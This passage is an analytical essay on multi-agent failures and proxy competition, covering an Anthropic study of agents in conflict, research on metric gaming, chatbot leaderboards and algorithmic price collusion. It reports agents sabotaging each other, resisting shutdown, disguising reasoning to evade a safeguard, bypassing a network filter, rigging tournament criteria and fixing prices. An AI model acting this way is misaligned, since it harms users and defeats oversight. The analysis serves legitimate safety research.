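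Newer models merged most of their requests, but the proportion merged is a proxy for working well together, and agents can raise it by avoiding each other. Anthropic therefore also measured how much of the code in each agent's files came from other agents. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview had reduced conflict by hardly sharing files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model in this experiment, both shared code and merged most of its changes.

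Whichever model built them, the games were all bad, with confusing controls and a speed unsuited to people. Anthropic blames this partly on the models' poor taste, which a single agent would presumably have too. So although the experiment gives fairly good evidence that larger groups of the older models waste more work on conflicts, it doesn't show that conflict ruined the games.

### Three agents and one backend

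In one of the study's experiments, Anthropic ran three copies of the same model at a time and gave them contradictory orders. Each was told to rewrite the same backend, the part of a program that runs on a server, in a different programming language. Each agent started with no information about the others. The researchers watched for four hours and ran 120 such episodes for each of six models, which Slashdot's *Anthropic Discovers AI Agents Given Conflicting Instructions* lists as Sonnet 4.6 and 5, Opus 4.6 and 4.8, and Mythos Preview and 5.

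Agents built on every model soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They shut down each other's programs, disguised their own and revoked each other's access. Anthropic classed a conflict as resolved by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if they all agreed on a way to stop, though some conflicts were never resolved.

With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all. Anthropic says the older models behaved this way because they repeatedly failed to consider what the other agents were trying to do. In many of the truces, agents recognised that the others were following different orders, removed their own malicious code and asked for a person to step in.

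The 98% figure describes only how the episodes ended. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent first won by force, then reversed its actions and agreed to a truce. Anthropic notes that these more capable models often locked others out before making peace. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models had mostly settled within two hours, but two hours of sabotage would be a serious problem for anyone relying on that backend.

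Whether this counts as a coordination failure depends on what the agents' goals were. The backend could not end up in three languages, so at least two agents had to fail at their assigned task however well they behaved. If each agent's goal was only to carry out its instruction, the goals were incompatible and the case falls outside Manheim's class. But a person who gives such an instruction normally also wants a backend that works. Anthropic makes a similar point about an instruction to buy shoes, which carries unstated limits on size, price and time. On this reading, the instructions were proxies for compatible goals, and the agents damaged what all three users would have wanted. One Mythos Preview agent came close to this view when it weighed locking the others out against "an infinite deploy war that makes prod [the live service] unusable".

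The second reading is more useful because it separates two losses. When orders conflict, someone will be disappointed, but the agents can still avoid the further loss that comes from fighting. The users and their wishes were imaginary, however. Anthropic also classified episodes by how the agents settled their dispute, not by whether the backend still worked, so the gap between proxy and goal is an inference.

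### Maths problems in a shared directory

Anthropic says that behaviour it had seen in real deployment inspired the migration test, but doesn't identify the episode. The most likely candidate is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a safety report published two months earlier. Both documents call the behaviour a multi-agent "turf war", but the connection is still an inference.

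The agents in the earlier episode were copies of Mythos 5 solving maths problems. A small fault in the software that launched them sometimes started several in the same working directory. They then shared files, tools and a limit on how many requests they could send. Many began shutting down the others and trying to avoid being shut down themselves, for example by disguising their programs or running decoys. Some also disguised the vocabulary of their reasoning because they wrongly believed that an automatic safeguard was stopping them when it found certain keywords there.

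This is a much clearer case of coordination failure than the migration test, because nobody had given the agents conflicting orders and one agent could solve its maths problem without preventing another from solving its own. They clashed only because a fault made them share a workspace.

It is less clear that the episode occurred in real use. Anthropic found it by monitoring most of its internal traffic, which included both ordinary work and evaluations, and the maths problems could have been part of either. Several agents were certainly pursuing objectives, and it is reasonable to treat each agent's progress on its own problems as a proxy for what the person running them wanted, which was solutions to all of them. But Anthropic doesn't report how many problems went unsolved because of the fighting, so it is unknown how much, if at all, the fighting hindered that goal.

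The episode also makes it hard to tell whether this behavior depends on having several agents. The agents that blamed a safeguard didn't think they were facing a rival, but they resisted anyway. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 sometimes got around restrictions with no other agent involved, as when it bypassed a network filter to reach blocked content. The conflict may therefore come from each agent's own habit of removing obstacles, including other agents with the same habit. To test this, researchers could give one agent the same task and have a simple program keep stopping its work. If the agent responded with disguises and decoys, interaction would explain why the conflict escalated but not why it began.

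Anthropic calls such clashes very rare and observed only one instance. They were rarer than behaviours that it found in less than 0.01% of the model responses it monitored. The rate among agents that share a workspace could still be high, because the monitored traffic presumably includes a lot of work in which an agent had no other agent to clash with.

Public records offer little more evidence. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a list of incidents that includes 21 from recent Anthropic system cards and 3 from an OpenAI post. The difference may reflect how much each company discloses as much as how its models behave. In *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR cautions that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to report or notice.

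### Rules that help and rules that agents can bend

Some clashes have a simple technical fix. After the migration results appeared, Thailand's computer emergency response team, ThaiCERT, recommended isolating AI workspaces from core systems, giving each agent only the access it needs and checking logs regularly (*Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other*). Separate directories would probably have prevented most of the fighting over the maths problems, since nobody meant those agents to share one. But separation can't resolve a dispute over a single backend, and somebody still has to divide a shared request limit.

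Agents that must share a resource need a rule for using it. In the contention model, capping every bid at 1 leaves the split unchanged and saves the 14 that two agents would have wasted by bidding 8 each. The cap needs enforcement, because an agent judged on its own output gains by bidding 2 while the other keeps to 1. Manheim cites the political economist Elinor Ostrom for the claim that people can limit the overuse of a common resource only if they anticipate or notice the conflict and can devise a reliable mechanism. The agents with the maths problems did not meet the first condition, since some misidentified what was stopping them.

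Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on protocols for cases like the flooded queue. It says the forum's success would depend on the agents' instructions and motivations and on how readily the model collaborates. Its own game-building groups had a forum, but the older models still left hundreds of changes unmerged. Assigning teams in advance or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

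Coordination also uses tokens. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that a group of agents typically uses 3 to 10 times as many tokens as one agent on an equivalent task, partly because the agents exchange messages and summarise their work for each other. If the task requires only the tokens a single agent uses, between two thirds and nine tenths of the group's tokens are overhead. In the contention model, this overhead would be a third use of funds, alongside capturing the resource and using it.

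Making rules can also take agents' time away from their task. The political scientist Andy Hall had AI agents write a constitution to guide their policy recommendations. Kozobarich recounts in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that the constitution grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000, and that the agents spent more time debating procedure than making policy, although they had incentives to do the opposite. Kozobarich saw something similar in the AI Village, a long-running project in which agents pursue shared goals in public. Within five minutes, a proposed scavenger hunt had turned into a worldwide scheme with buried time capsules, environmental sensors and a dashboard. In both cases, the agents put their effort into something other than the goal, even though they weren't fighting over anything.

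Better coordination can also cause harm. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson writes that developers want agents to cooperate without secretly colluding, and to resist exploitation without starting turf wars. Training that improves one of these behaviors may worsen another. A channel that helps agents share a queue could also help them fix prices. Some agents in the Anthropic study fixed prices when they had a private channel.

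Manheim warns that agents can exploit coordination mechanisms, though he adds that algorithmic game theory offers ways to design some that resist exploitation. In several migration episodes with Mythos 5, the agents agreed to settle their conflict with a tournament that compared how well the application performed in each language. In one episode, the agent assigned to Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust. In its reasoning, it reminded itself not to appear to be "metric shopping". The other two agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' orders.

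The study counts such an agreement as a truce, so a high truce rate doesn't guarantee fair settlements. The tournament was a proxy for which language would serve the users best, and a party with a stake in the result had influenced what it measured. Stopping the fighting had some value, but two of the three users would have had the decision go against them without being consulted. The agents that called in a person left the decision to someone who might have the authority to make it.

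## Competition for the same score

Unlike the Mythos 5 agents that settled their conflict with a tournament, most competitors can't argue over how they are scored. Hiring committees count publications, video platforms measure how long people watch, and a popular website ranks chatbots by users' votes. Anyone who wants the job, the audience or the customers needs a good score, whatever they think of the measure.

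Suppose four laboratories each publish four papers a year, and a funder supports the two with the most papers, drawing lots if there is a tie. One laboratory starts splitting every result into two papers and publishes eight. It is now certain of funding, and the other three compete for the remaining place. Their chances have dropped from a half to a third, although their work is as good as before, so they can either split their results too or accept the worse odds. Once they all do it, each laboratory's chance is a half again, but each paper contains half as much as it did at the start.

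A laboratory that cares about research and despises splitting its results faces the same choice, because the funder looks only at the number of papers. That number is also a poor guide while some laboratories split their results and others don't, since a difference between two laboratories may reflect only splitting. Higher bids in Manheim's contention model also cancel out and leave everyone poorer. Those bidders waste only their own funds, but rivals for a score can also make it less reliable for anyone who uses it.

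### Worse methods without cheating

A ranking can degrade research even if nobody tries to exploit it. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) simulated 100 laboratories that never cheat and never change their methods to publish more. Methods spread only because successful laboratories train the people who start new laboratories.

Each laboratory has a power, which is its probability of detecting a real effect, and puts some effort into avoiding false positives. In the most instructive runs, Smaldino and McElreath fixed power at 0.8 and let effort *e* vary between 1 and 100, starting at 75. In each time step, a laboratory begins a study with probability 1 − 0.2 log<sub>10</sub> *e*, so more effort slows it down. A study of a false hypothesis gives a positive result with probability 0.8 / (1 + 0.2*e*). One in ten new hypotheses is true. Journals publish every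 positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones.

These rules determine what a laboratory that tests only new hypotheses will publish on average:

| Effort | Papers per 100 time steps | True findings | False findings | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 7.8 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 36% |
| 15 | 19.9 | 6.1 | 13.8 | 69% |
| 1 | 68.0 | 8.0 | 60.0 | 88% |

At the end of each time step, the oldest of ten randomly chosen laboratories closes. The laboratory with the most accumulated rewards from publishing, out of a second random sample of ten, founds a successor. The successor inherits its founder's level of effort, occasionally with a small random change. Over a million time steps, effort fell and the share of false discoveries rose.

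In the table, the least careful laboratory also publishes more true findings than the most careful one, because it runs more studies and its carelessness doesn't reduce its power. If the goal were only to produce as many true findings as possible, a higher paper count would still indicate better performance. Readers are worse off, however, because they can't tell the 8 true findings from the 60 false ones. Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge that treating effort and power as independent is a simplification. If careless work also missed more real effects, the careless laboratories' lead in true findings would shrink or disappear.

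Smaldino and McElreath then tested conditions that favored replication. Journals published all replications, and each earned half as much credit as a new finding. A laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times the credit it had gained by publishing it. When laboratories could inherit a tendency to replicate, replications rose from 1% of studies to about 8%, but effort fell much faster. More than half of tests of new hypotheses came to yield positive results, though only one in ten hypotheses was true. When the researchers forced half of all studies to be replications, effort declined more slowly but still fell to its minimum.

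In a simpler version without inheritance, they compared laboratories at effort 75 with others at effort 15. With enough replication, the careful laboratories scored higher on average, but the highest scores belonged to careless ones that escaped detection. In the full model, each new laboratory descends from the highest-scoring of ten, so a few lucky careless laboratories can shape the next generation even if most careless ones do badly.

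The decline depends on having several laboratories. With only one, each successor would inherit its methods with random changes, and nothing would favour less effort over more. However, selection does the optimising in this model. The laboratories aren't agents that choose actions to raise a metric, so the model is an awkward fit for a test that requires at least two optimisers.

Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. On average, studies had a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and that chance did not improve over the period despite repeated and widely cited appeals for higher power. They also cite a survey of junior evolutionary biologists hired by the French research agency CNRS. Their average number of publications when hired rose from 12.5 in 2005 to 22 in 2013.

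The hiring figures are consistent with an escalating score. The statistical power figures are harder to interpret, because the model predicts a decline and the reviews found no trend. Research methods may already have reached a stable low by 1960, or some pressure other than competition may keep studies small. For example, a scientist with no rivals but a limited budget might also run small studies. Smaldino and McElreath call the empirical evidence persuasive but not conclusive, and they point out that plenty of good science survives, partly because many committees look at more than the number of papers.

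### Competitors who value the goal

The simulated laboratories have no preferences, so they can't resist the pressure on their methods. *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (Braganza, 2018) describes a model in which agents can resist such pressure, because they get some satisfaction from serving the goal as well as from staying in business. These agents could represent scientists, companies or hospitals.

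He represents the proxy and the goal as two directions, 45° apart in the standard case. Each agent aims its effort in some direction, usually between the two, and the effort counts towards each to the extent that it points that way. One unit of effort aimed straight at the goal adds 1 to the goal and about 0.71 to the proxy, and one unit aimed straight at the proxy does the reverse. An agent that aims only at the goal therefore needs about 1.41 units of effort to match the proxy score a rival gets from one unit aimed at the proxy. Because the cost of effort rises with its square, the agent's cost is twice the rival's.

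In every round, each agent adjusts its effort based on its contribution to the goal, its proxy score relative to the survival cut-off, and the cost of the work. If competition is set at 0.9, only the top 10% are above the cut-off. In the standard runs, each agent below it has a 10% chance of elimination per round. The offspring of a randomly chosen winner replaces each eliminated agent and works in nearly the same direction as its parent.

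When competition was intense, agents oriented towards the goal tended to give up first, even if they were talented. Some agents below the cut-off contributed more to the goal than many above it. The average direction of work drifted towards the proxy but stopped before reaching it. Where it stopped depended mainly on how informative the proxy was about the goal and how strongly the agents valued the goal. The share of losers, which Braganza varied from 10% to 90%, changed how fast the drift happened but had little effect on where it stopped. The number of agents mainly affected how much the outcome varied between runs.

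Braganza calls this resting point "lock-in" because the system stays there even though the agents know what their work does to the goal, and care. The published version, *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022), gives standardised tests and journal impact factors as examples of measures that persist despite widespread dissatisfaction.

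If competition affects only the speed of the decline, reducing it delays the outcome but doesn't change it. Braganza therefore recommends better proxies and stronger commitment to the goal. But he did not test a system with no losers, and in his model the proxy matters to agents only because some of them will lose. So the result means that mild competition eventually corrupts about as much as fierce competition, not that the same decline would happen without competition.

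In a more hopeful variation, agents could choose their direction as well as their effort. The population then settled almost at once, about twice as far from pure proxy-chasing as it did without that choice. An inherited method can spread even though the people using it would prefer another, but people who can change their methods may accept a somewhat lower score to do work they value.

Manheim's definition of a multi-agent failure requires that the agents harm their own outcomes. It is often unclear whether a contest meets this condition, but Braganza's model does. As competition rises, its agents become worse off on average, because they work harder while a fixed share of them still has to lose. Yet Manheim mentions "Proxyeconomics" only in a list of names for the failures that a single optimiser can produce. His nearest multi-agent class is accidental steering, but an agent in his threshold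 model loses nothing by holding back while the others push ahead, whereas an agent in a ranking loses its place.

The two simulations differ in how far the decline goes because they are built on different assumptions about whether good intentions affect what people do. Neither measures how much of the trouble in real science or markets it explains.

### Language models trained to win an audience

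In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) make the most direct claim that competition corrupts AI systems. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article.

Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 personas, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up British actor from *Galaxy Quest*. Each persona read two messages, commented on them and chose one. In rejection fine-tuning, El and Zou trained the model to produce the message that most of the audience preferred and discarded the other. In text feedback, they also trained it to predict the personas' comments.

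They then compared each trained model with its untrained version on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. Trained models won between 50.1% and 57.5% of these comparisons. GPT-4o also checked each message for problems. The table gives the percentage it flagged, averaged over three runs.

| Problem and task | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
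| Misrepresentation, sales | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| Misrepresentation, sales | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Populism, elections | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| Populism, elections | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation, elections | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| Disinformation, elections | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Unsafe encouragement, social media | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
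| Unsafe encouragement, social media | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation, social media | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| Disinformation, social media | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

The abstract gives relative increases, which sound more dramatic than the absolute ones. The largest, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79% with text feedback, or about 32 more flagged posts out of 1,024. The increase was consistent across the three runs of the check, so it is probably real. But Llama's disinformation fell by more than a quarter in the same task with the same training, even though its posts also became more popular.

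Other headline figures are weaker. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both come from Llama, but the sales figure is from rejection fine-tuning and the deception figure is from text feedback. With rejection fine-tuning, flagged pitches rose by only 5.7%. The 14.0% also depends on a single run of the check. In the other two runs, GPT-4o flagged exactly 2.54% of pitches both before and after training. The election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

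The label "disinformation" is also broad. It applies to a message with any number or quantitative claim that is missing from the prompt, so a true statistic that the model remembered would count. A more troubling example from El and Zou is a post about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, in which a model trained with text feedback gave the death toll as 80, while the article had reported at least 78.

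The results changed when El and Zou replaced the fictional biographies with short demographic profiles giving age, sex, education, income and type of area. Populism and misrepresentation still rose, by 19% and 18% on average. Disinformation in elections did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. El and Zou conclude that the effect varies with the audience and the type of problem.

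They also tested whether real people would respond like the simulated shoppers by asking participants to choose between product descriptions that Llama wrote before and after training with text feedback. The participants preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. The statistical test treats these choices as independent, but only 38 people made them and they judged the same 49 pairs of descriptions, so it probably overstates the certainty. The check also covered only one model and one task, and measured only whether the descriptions were persuasive. It therefore supports the claim that the training makes better sales copy, but provides little evidence about whether people reward deception.

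The larger problem is that both messages came from the same model during training. No rival company adjusted its pitches in response, and no model had to copy a competitor's trick to avoid losing customers. In the final comparison, the opponent was a frozen earlier version of the model. El and Zou's "competition" is therefore a way of collecting the audience's preferences, and they report no condition without a second message.

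The researchers could easily run a version without competition by having the same personas rate one message at a time and training the model on the highest-rated messages. If flagged messages increased as much, the cause would be optimisation for approval, which needs only one agent. A further experiment could train two models against each other for several rounds and test whether each got worse because the other did. Until someone makes these comparisons, the study is evidence that a model trained to please an audience sometimes misleads it, as Pan and colleagues' work on faulty rewards would suggest, but it doesn't demonstrate an effect of competition.

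### Tests, waiting times and watch time

There are real cases in institutions that judge people by metrics, though many involve gaming without competition. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) collects several. In the 2000s, the English health service set targets for waiting times in emergency departments. Some hospitals kept patients waiting outside in queues of ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and called them beds. Official figures showed that hospitals saw 90% of patients within four hours, but in a survey only 69% of patients said they had been seen in that time.

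This is an unusually good measurement of the gap between a proxy and what it stood for, because the patients had no target to meet. But a hospital can game a fixed four-hour limit even if no other hospital exists, so the case doesn't show a failure caused by interaction among agents.

The interaction is easier to see in American schools. When officials began to judge teachers mainly by their pupils' test scores, some teachers and principals altered the results. An honest teacher who took over a class with inflated scores would then appear to have made the pupils worse, because their scores fell back to normal. Thomas and Uminsky note that such a teacher could be penalized or even dismissed. A teacher can alter test papers without having any competitors, but the honest teacher's bad score depends on someone else having cheated. That score also gives the next teacher a reason to cheat, and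 any dismissals remove teachers who refuse to.

The same process seems likely to occur in engagement ranking, where a platform promotes whatever attracts the most clicks or viewing time. Google used viewing time on YouTube as a proxy for satisfaction, and said in 2012 that more watching was a sign of happier viewers. Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer and founder of the monitoring group AlgoTransparency, argued that this rewarded conspiracy theories, because people who believe the rest of the media is lying will keep watching YouTube. If he is right, video makers who compete for recommendations have a reason to produce more conspiracy videos.

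In one week of April 2019, Chaslot collected data on 84,695 videos and found that YouTube recommended the Russian state broadcaster RT from an exceptionally wide range of other channels. He took this as a sign that Russians had become skilled at manipulating the algorithm. However, the RT video in question drew only about 55,000 views, and a broad spread of recommendations doesn't show whether RT did anything to get them.

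YouTube clearly passes the first two tests, since it involves billions of viewing decisions and many competing publishers, and the proxy and the goal can both be named. The evidence for the remaining tests is thin. Nobody in these examples measured viewers' satisfaction separately from their viewing time. The interaction test is even harder to pass, because a platform that maximises watch time could promote existing conspiracy videos even if no publisher changed what it made. To establish competitive decay, an investigator would need to record what publishers produced before and after a change in the ranking. The strongest evidence would come from publishers who disliked the new material but made it because their rivals were taking their audience.

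### Private tests on a chatbot leaderboard

AI developers compete for ratings on Chatbot Arena, a public website launched in 2023. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site converts these votes into a rating that accounts for the strength of each model's opponents. Developers, journalists and researchers began treating the rating as a standard measure of which model was best. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warned that this reliance could lead models to overfit to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

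*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that the site let a few developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 versions in a single month before it released Llama 4. Google, OpenAI and Amazon also used private testing extensively.

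Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. If each measured rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 identical versions will on average score about 20 points too high. This is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. If the versions really differ, the developer may also have found a better model, but its published rating will still tend to be too high. Singh and colleagues confirmed the advantage with simulations and with private submissions of their own.

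A developer could inflate its rating this way even without competitors, but rivals matter because readers use the ratings to compare models. A developer whose rating is 20 points too high moves past competitors whose models have not changed, and they can recover their positions by testing privately too. But only a favoured group of developers knew they could, so the rest could not respond in kind. Singh and colleagues say they learned of the practice in November 2024, when they asked the organisers why one of their own models appeared so rarely. The data don't show whether one company's private tests prompted another's.

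Developers also gain from Chatbot Arena's data, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of that data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with openly available weights together received 29.7%. In one experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

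They interpret this as a danger of overfitting. The result is evidence that access to the data can move a model up the ranking. But the prompts come from real users, and a model that answers them better has improved at something people want. The rating diverges from general quality only to the extent that the improvement doesn't carry over to other uses. Publishing scores selectively is a clearer failure, because it makes a rating misleading even as a measure of what the site's visitors prefer.

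Singh and colleagues have a stake in the leaderboard, because several of them work at Cohere, an AI company that had submitted models to it, and the study grew out of that experience. They acknowledge this, and also recognise how much work the organisers do to run a free public service. In December 2024, the organisers published a policy promising to show models at consistent rates. Singh and colleagues report that large differences continued, with models from OpenAI or Google appearing at up to ten times the highest rate for models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI.

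The leaderboard comes closer than watch time to passing all five tests. People relied on it, several companies were trying to raise their ratings, and the rating was meant to reflect how good a model is. The evidence that selective publication causes bias is strong, but the size of the resulting error in the public rankings is less certain. Interaction between companies explains why some models ranked below others that were no better, but not why a company's own rating was too high.

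To address that second problem, Singh and colleagues suggest limiting each provider to about three private versions at a time. But with the same random error as before, the best of three identical versions would still score about 8 points too high. They also want the site to publish every score permanently. That would help more than the limit, because anyone could see the losing versions' scores alongside the winner's.

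## Pricing algorithms that stop competing

Too much competition among the laboratories and chatbot developers hurt the people who relied on their scores. Sellers can cause the opposite problem by competing too little. Two petrol stations on the same road both earn more if neither undercuts the other, but competition law forbids them to agree not to. If each station lets a program that learns from experience set its prices, the two programs may settle on high prices without any agreement.

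### Whose measure fails

Sellers that profit by not competing fall outside Manheim's definition, since they don't harm themselves. Their customers lose, but not because the customers relied on a metric that stopped working. The competition authority is the party whose proxy fails.

Competition authorities want rivalry to keep prices down, but they can't directly observe whether it does, because a high price may also reflect high costs or strong demand. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, explain that authorities have therefore looked mainly for explicit communication between competitors, and much less at high prices or at the pricing rules firms follow. In practice, authorities treat firms as competing if they decide separately and don't communicate.

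That inference depends on how hard people find it to collude without communicating. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a review of early laboratory experiments with human sellers. Such collusion was frequent with two sellers, rare with three and almost unknown with four or more, although some later experiments found more of it in larger groups. If programs collude this way more easily than people, separate decisions no longer indicate competition. This can happen without anyone gaming the authority's proxy, because the programs, while only pursuing profit, take the market into conditions that experience with human sellers doesn't cover, much as in the extremal variant of Goodhart's law.

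Economists distinguish collusion from other causes of high prices. Calvano and colleagues use a definition by the economist Joseph Harrington, which requires a scheme of rewards and punishments that gives each firm a reason to keep its price up. A seller that charges too much by mistake is losing money and will probably lower its price once it has better software, but better software gives a seller no reason to cut its price if the cut would start a price war.

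### How two programs learn to keep prices high

The two programs that raised the price of a biology book above $23 million followed fixed formulas. Calvano and colleagues simulated programs that instead learn a pricing rule by trial and error.

In their basic market, two firms sell similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. In every period, both firms simultaneously choose a price from a list of 15. Each product has an appeal of *e*<sup>4(2 − price)</sup>, where *e* is about 2.718. A firm's share of the customers is its product's appeal divided by the sum of both products' appeals and 1, where the 1 represents the option of buying neither.

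At the competitive price of about 1.47, neither firm could earn more in that period by changing its price alone. At about 1.92, the monopoly price, their combined profit is as high as possible. Calvano and colleagues measure where a market lies between these two with a profit index:

index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The demand formula gives these results when both firms charge the same price:

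| Price | Share of customers per firm | Profit per firm | Profit index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 0.47 | 0.223 | 0 |
| 1.78 | 0.41 | 0.323 | 0.87 |
| 1.92 | 0.37 | 0.337 | 1 |

At a price of 1.78, the firms already get most of the benefit of a monopoly, but each has a reason to undercut the other. If one firm cuts its price to 1.60 while the other stays at 1.78, its profit for that period rises by 10%, to 0.355, and the other's falls by 30%, to 0.225. If the market lasted only one period, both firms would have reason to cut their prices until they reached the competitive level. When they compete repeatedly, a firm also has to consider how its rival will respond to a price cut.

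The programs use Q-learning, the same trial-and-error method as the simulated investors that all withdrew from their fund. Each program keeps a table with 225 rows, one for every pair of prices the two firms could have charged in the previous period, and 15 columns, one for every price it could charge now. Each of the 3,375 cells holds an estimate of the total profit that would follow from charging that column's price after that row's pair of prices, with each period's profit counting 95% as much as the previous period's.

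After every choice, the program updates one cell. In the main runs, the new value is 85% of the old estimate plus 15% of a fresh estimate, which is the profit just earned plus 95% of the best value in the next row. Suppose a cell holds 6.00, the program earns 0.323, and the best value in the next row is 6.20. The fresh estimate is 0.323 + 5.89 = 6.213, so the cell rises to about 6.03. The same rule can lead a program to avoid price cuts that trigger retaliation. If undercutting leads to a row in which the rival charges a low price, the low values in that row gradually reduce the estimated value of undercutting.

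A program usually picks the price with the highest value in its current row, but it sometimes picks at random to try others. In the main runs, the share of random choices falls from 100% at the start to about 67% after 100,000 periods and about 2% after a million. The programs start with no information about the market, cannot send messages and are not told to collude.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of learning speed and exploration. Nearly all sessions settled into stable behaviour. The average profit index ranged from 0.7 to 0.9 across the combinations and was 0.85 in the main runs. In just over a quarter of sessions, both programs charged the same constant price. In the rest, they charged different prices, repeated a cycle of prices, or did both.

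To find out what kept prices up, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period and then let it return to its own strategy. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program responded by cutting its price about 13%, to roughly 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut could raise profit for one period, but it reduced the total discounted profit of the firm that made it by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

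The response to small cuts is the best evidence that this was punishment. After a small forced cut, both programs lowered their prices further in the next period before raising them again. If prices had only been drifting back to their earlier level, they would have started to rise at once.

### Objections to the simulation

Programs can also charge high prices because they have learned badly. Calvano and colleagues discuss an earlier simulation by Waltman and Kaymak, in which Q-learning firms chose how much to produce. The firms restricted output, which raises prices, but they restricted it even more when they had no memory and so couldn't punish rivals. Commercial software could go wrong in a similar way. A program that ignores rivals when estimating demand may underestimate how many customers a higher price drives away.

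Calvano and colleagues responded by removing the conditions that collusion needs. Programs with no memory of past prices earned only slightly more than competitive profits. The researchers also reduced the weight that programs gave to future profit, so that punishment mattered less. When the weight on the next period's profit fell from 95% to 35%, the profit index fell from 0.85 to 0.16. Up to 0.12 of that 0.16 could arise because the price list doesn't contain the exact competitive price. In the main runs, about half of the sessions ended with each program playing the best possible reply to the other, and on average the programs lost only 0.2% of their profit by not playing the best reply.

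This answer is convincing for the basic market but less so for the variation in which a firm entered and left at random. There the index fell below 0.6 but stayed far above the competitive level. Fewer than 10% of those sessions ended with the firms playing best replies to each other, and in many cases a price cut would have raised a firm's profit. Some of the high prices were therefore probably mistakes. Customers pay the same whether or not a high price is a mistake, but mistakes should become rarer as pricing software improves.

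Slow learning is a more practical objection. The programs needed 850,000 periods on average to settle with mid-range settings. If each period lasted five minutes, that would take about eight years, and few firms would wait that long for a program to stop experimenting with its prices.

However, profits begin to rise well before the programs settle, and a firm could train its program in a simulation first. To test whether such training would carry over, Calvano and colleagues paired each trained program with one it had not trained with. The profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.2, so most of what a program had learned applied only to its original opponent. The index then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, though to a somewhat lower level. If each period lasted five minutes, that recovery could still take months. Calvano and colleagues leave the time scale as an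 open question and note that faster learning methods exist.

The two programs were also alike, which may have made coordination easier. Collusion persisted when the researchers varied the firms' costs and number. When one firm's costs were a quarter of the other's, the index was still 0.71. With three similar firms it was 0.64, and with four it was 0.56, which is much more collusion than the early experiments found among people. The researchers also tried programs that learned and explored at different rates, but they did not pair Q-learning with a different kind of algorithm, a gap they acknowledge. Clark and Ershov note that, in other research, mixtures of algorithms sometimes make a market more competitive. The simulation therefore shows that programs can collude silently, but not that they usually do when firms buy different software.

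### Petrol stations in Germany

Pricing programs can easily track petrol prices in Germany, where disclosure rules create a detailed record of what stations charge. This record provides training data and lets a program detect a rival's price cut almost immediately. According to trade publications, AI pricing software became widely available to German stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied what happened to stations' margins, the difference between price and cost.

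They had no list of stations that had bought the software, so they inferred adoption from behaviour. They looked for sudden changes in four measures: how often a station changed its price each day, how quickly it responded to competitors, and how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each measure, they found the week with the strongest statistical evidence of a change. They classed a station as an adopter if at least two of its four changes fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when the software was spreading.

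Stations with rising margins might have been more likely to buy the software, which could bias a simple comparison of adopters with other stations. Assad and colleagues therefore used the share of a brand's stations with the software to predict whether a particular station would adopt it, since headquarters may support or subsidise the software for reasons unrelated to conditions at one station. This method assumes that the brand's decision affects a station's margin only through the software. If headquarters introduced another pricing policy at the same time, the estimate would include that policy's effect too.

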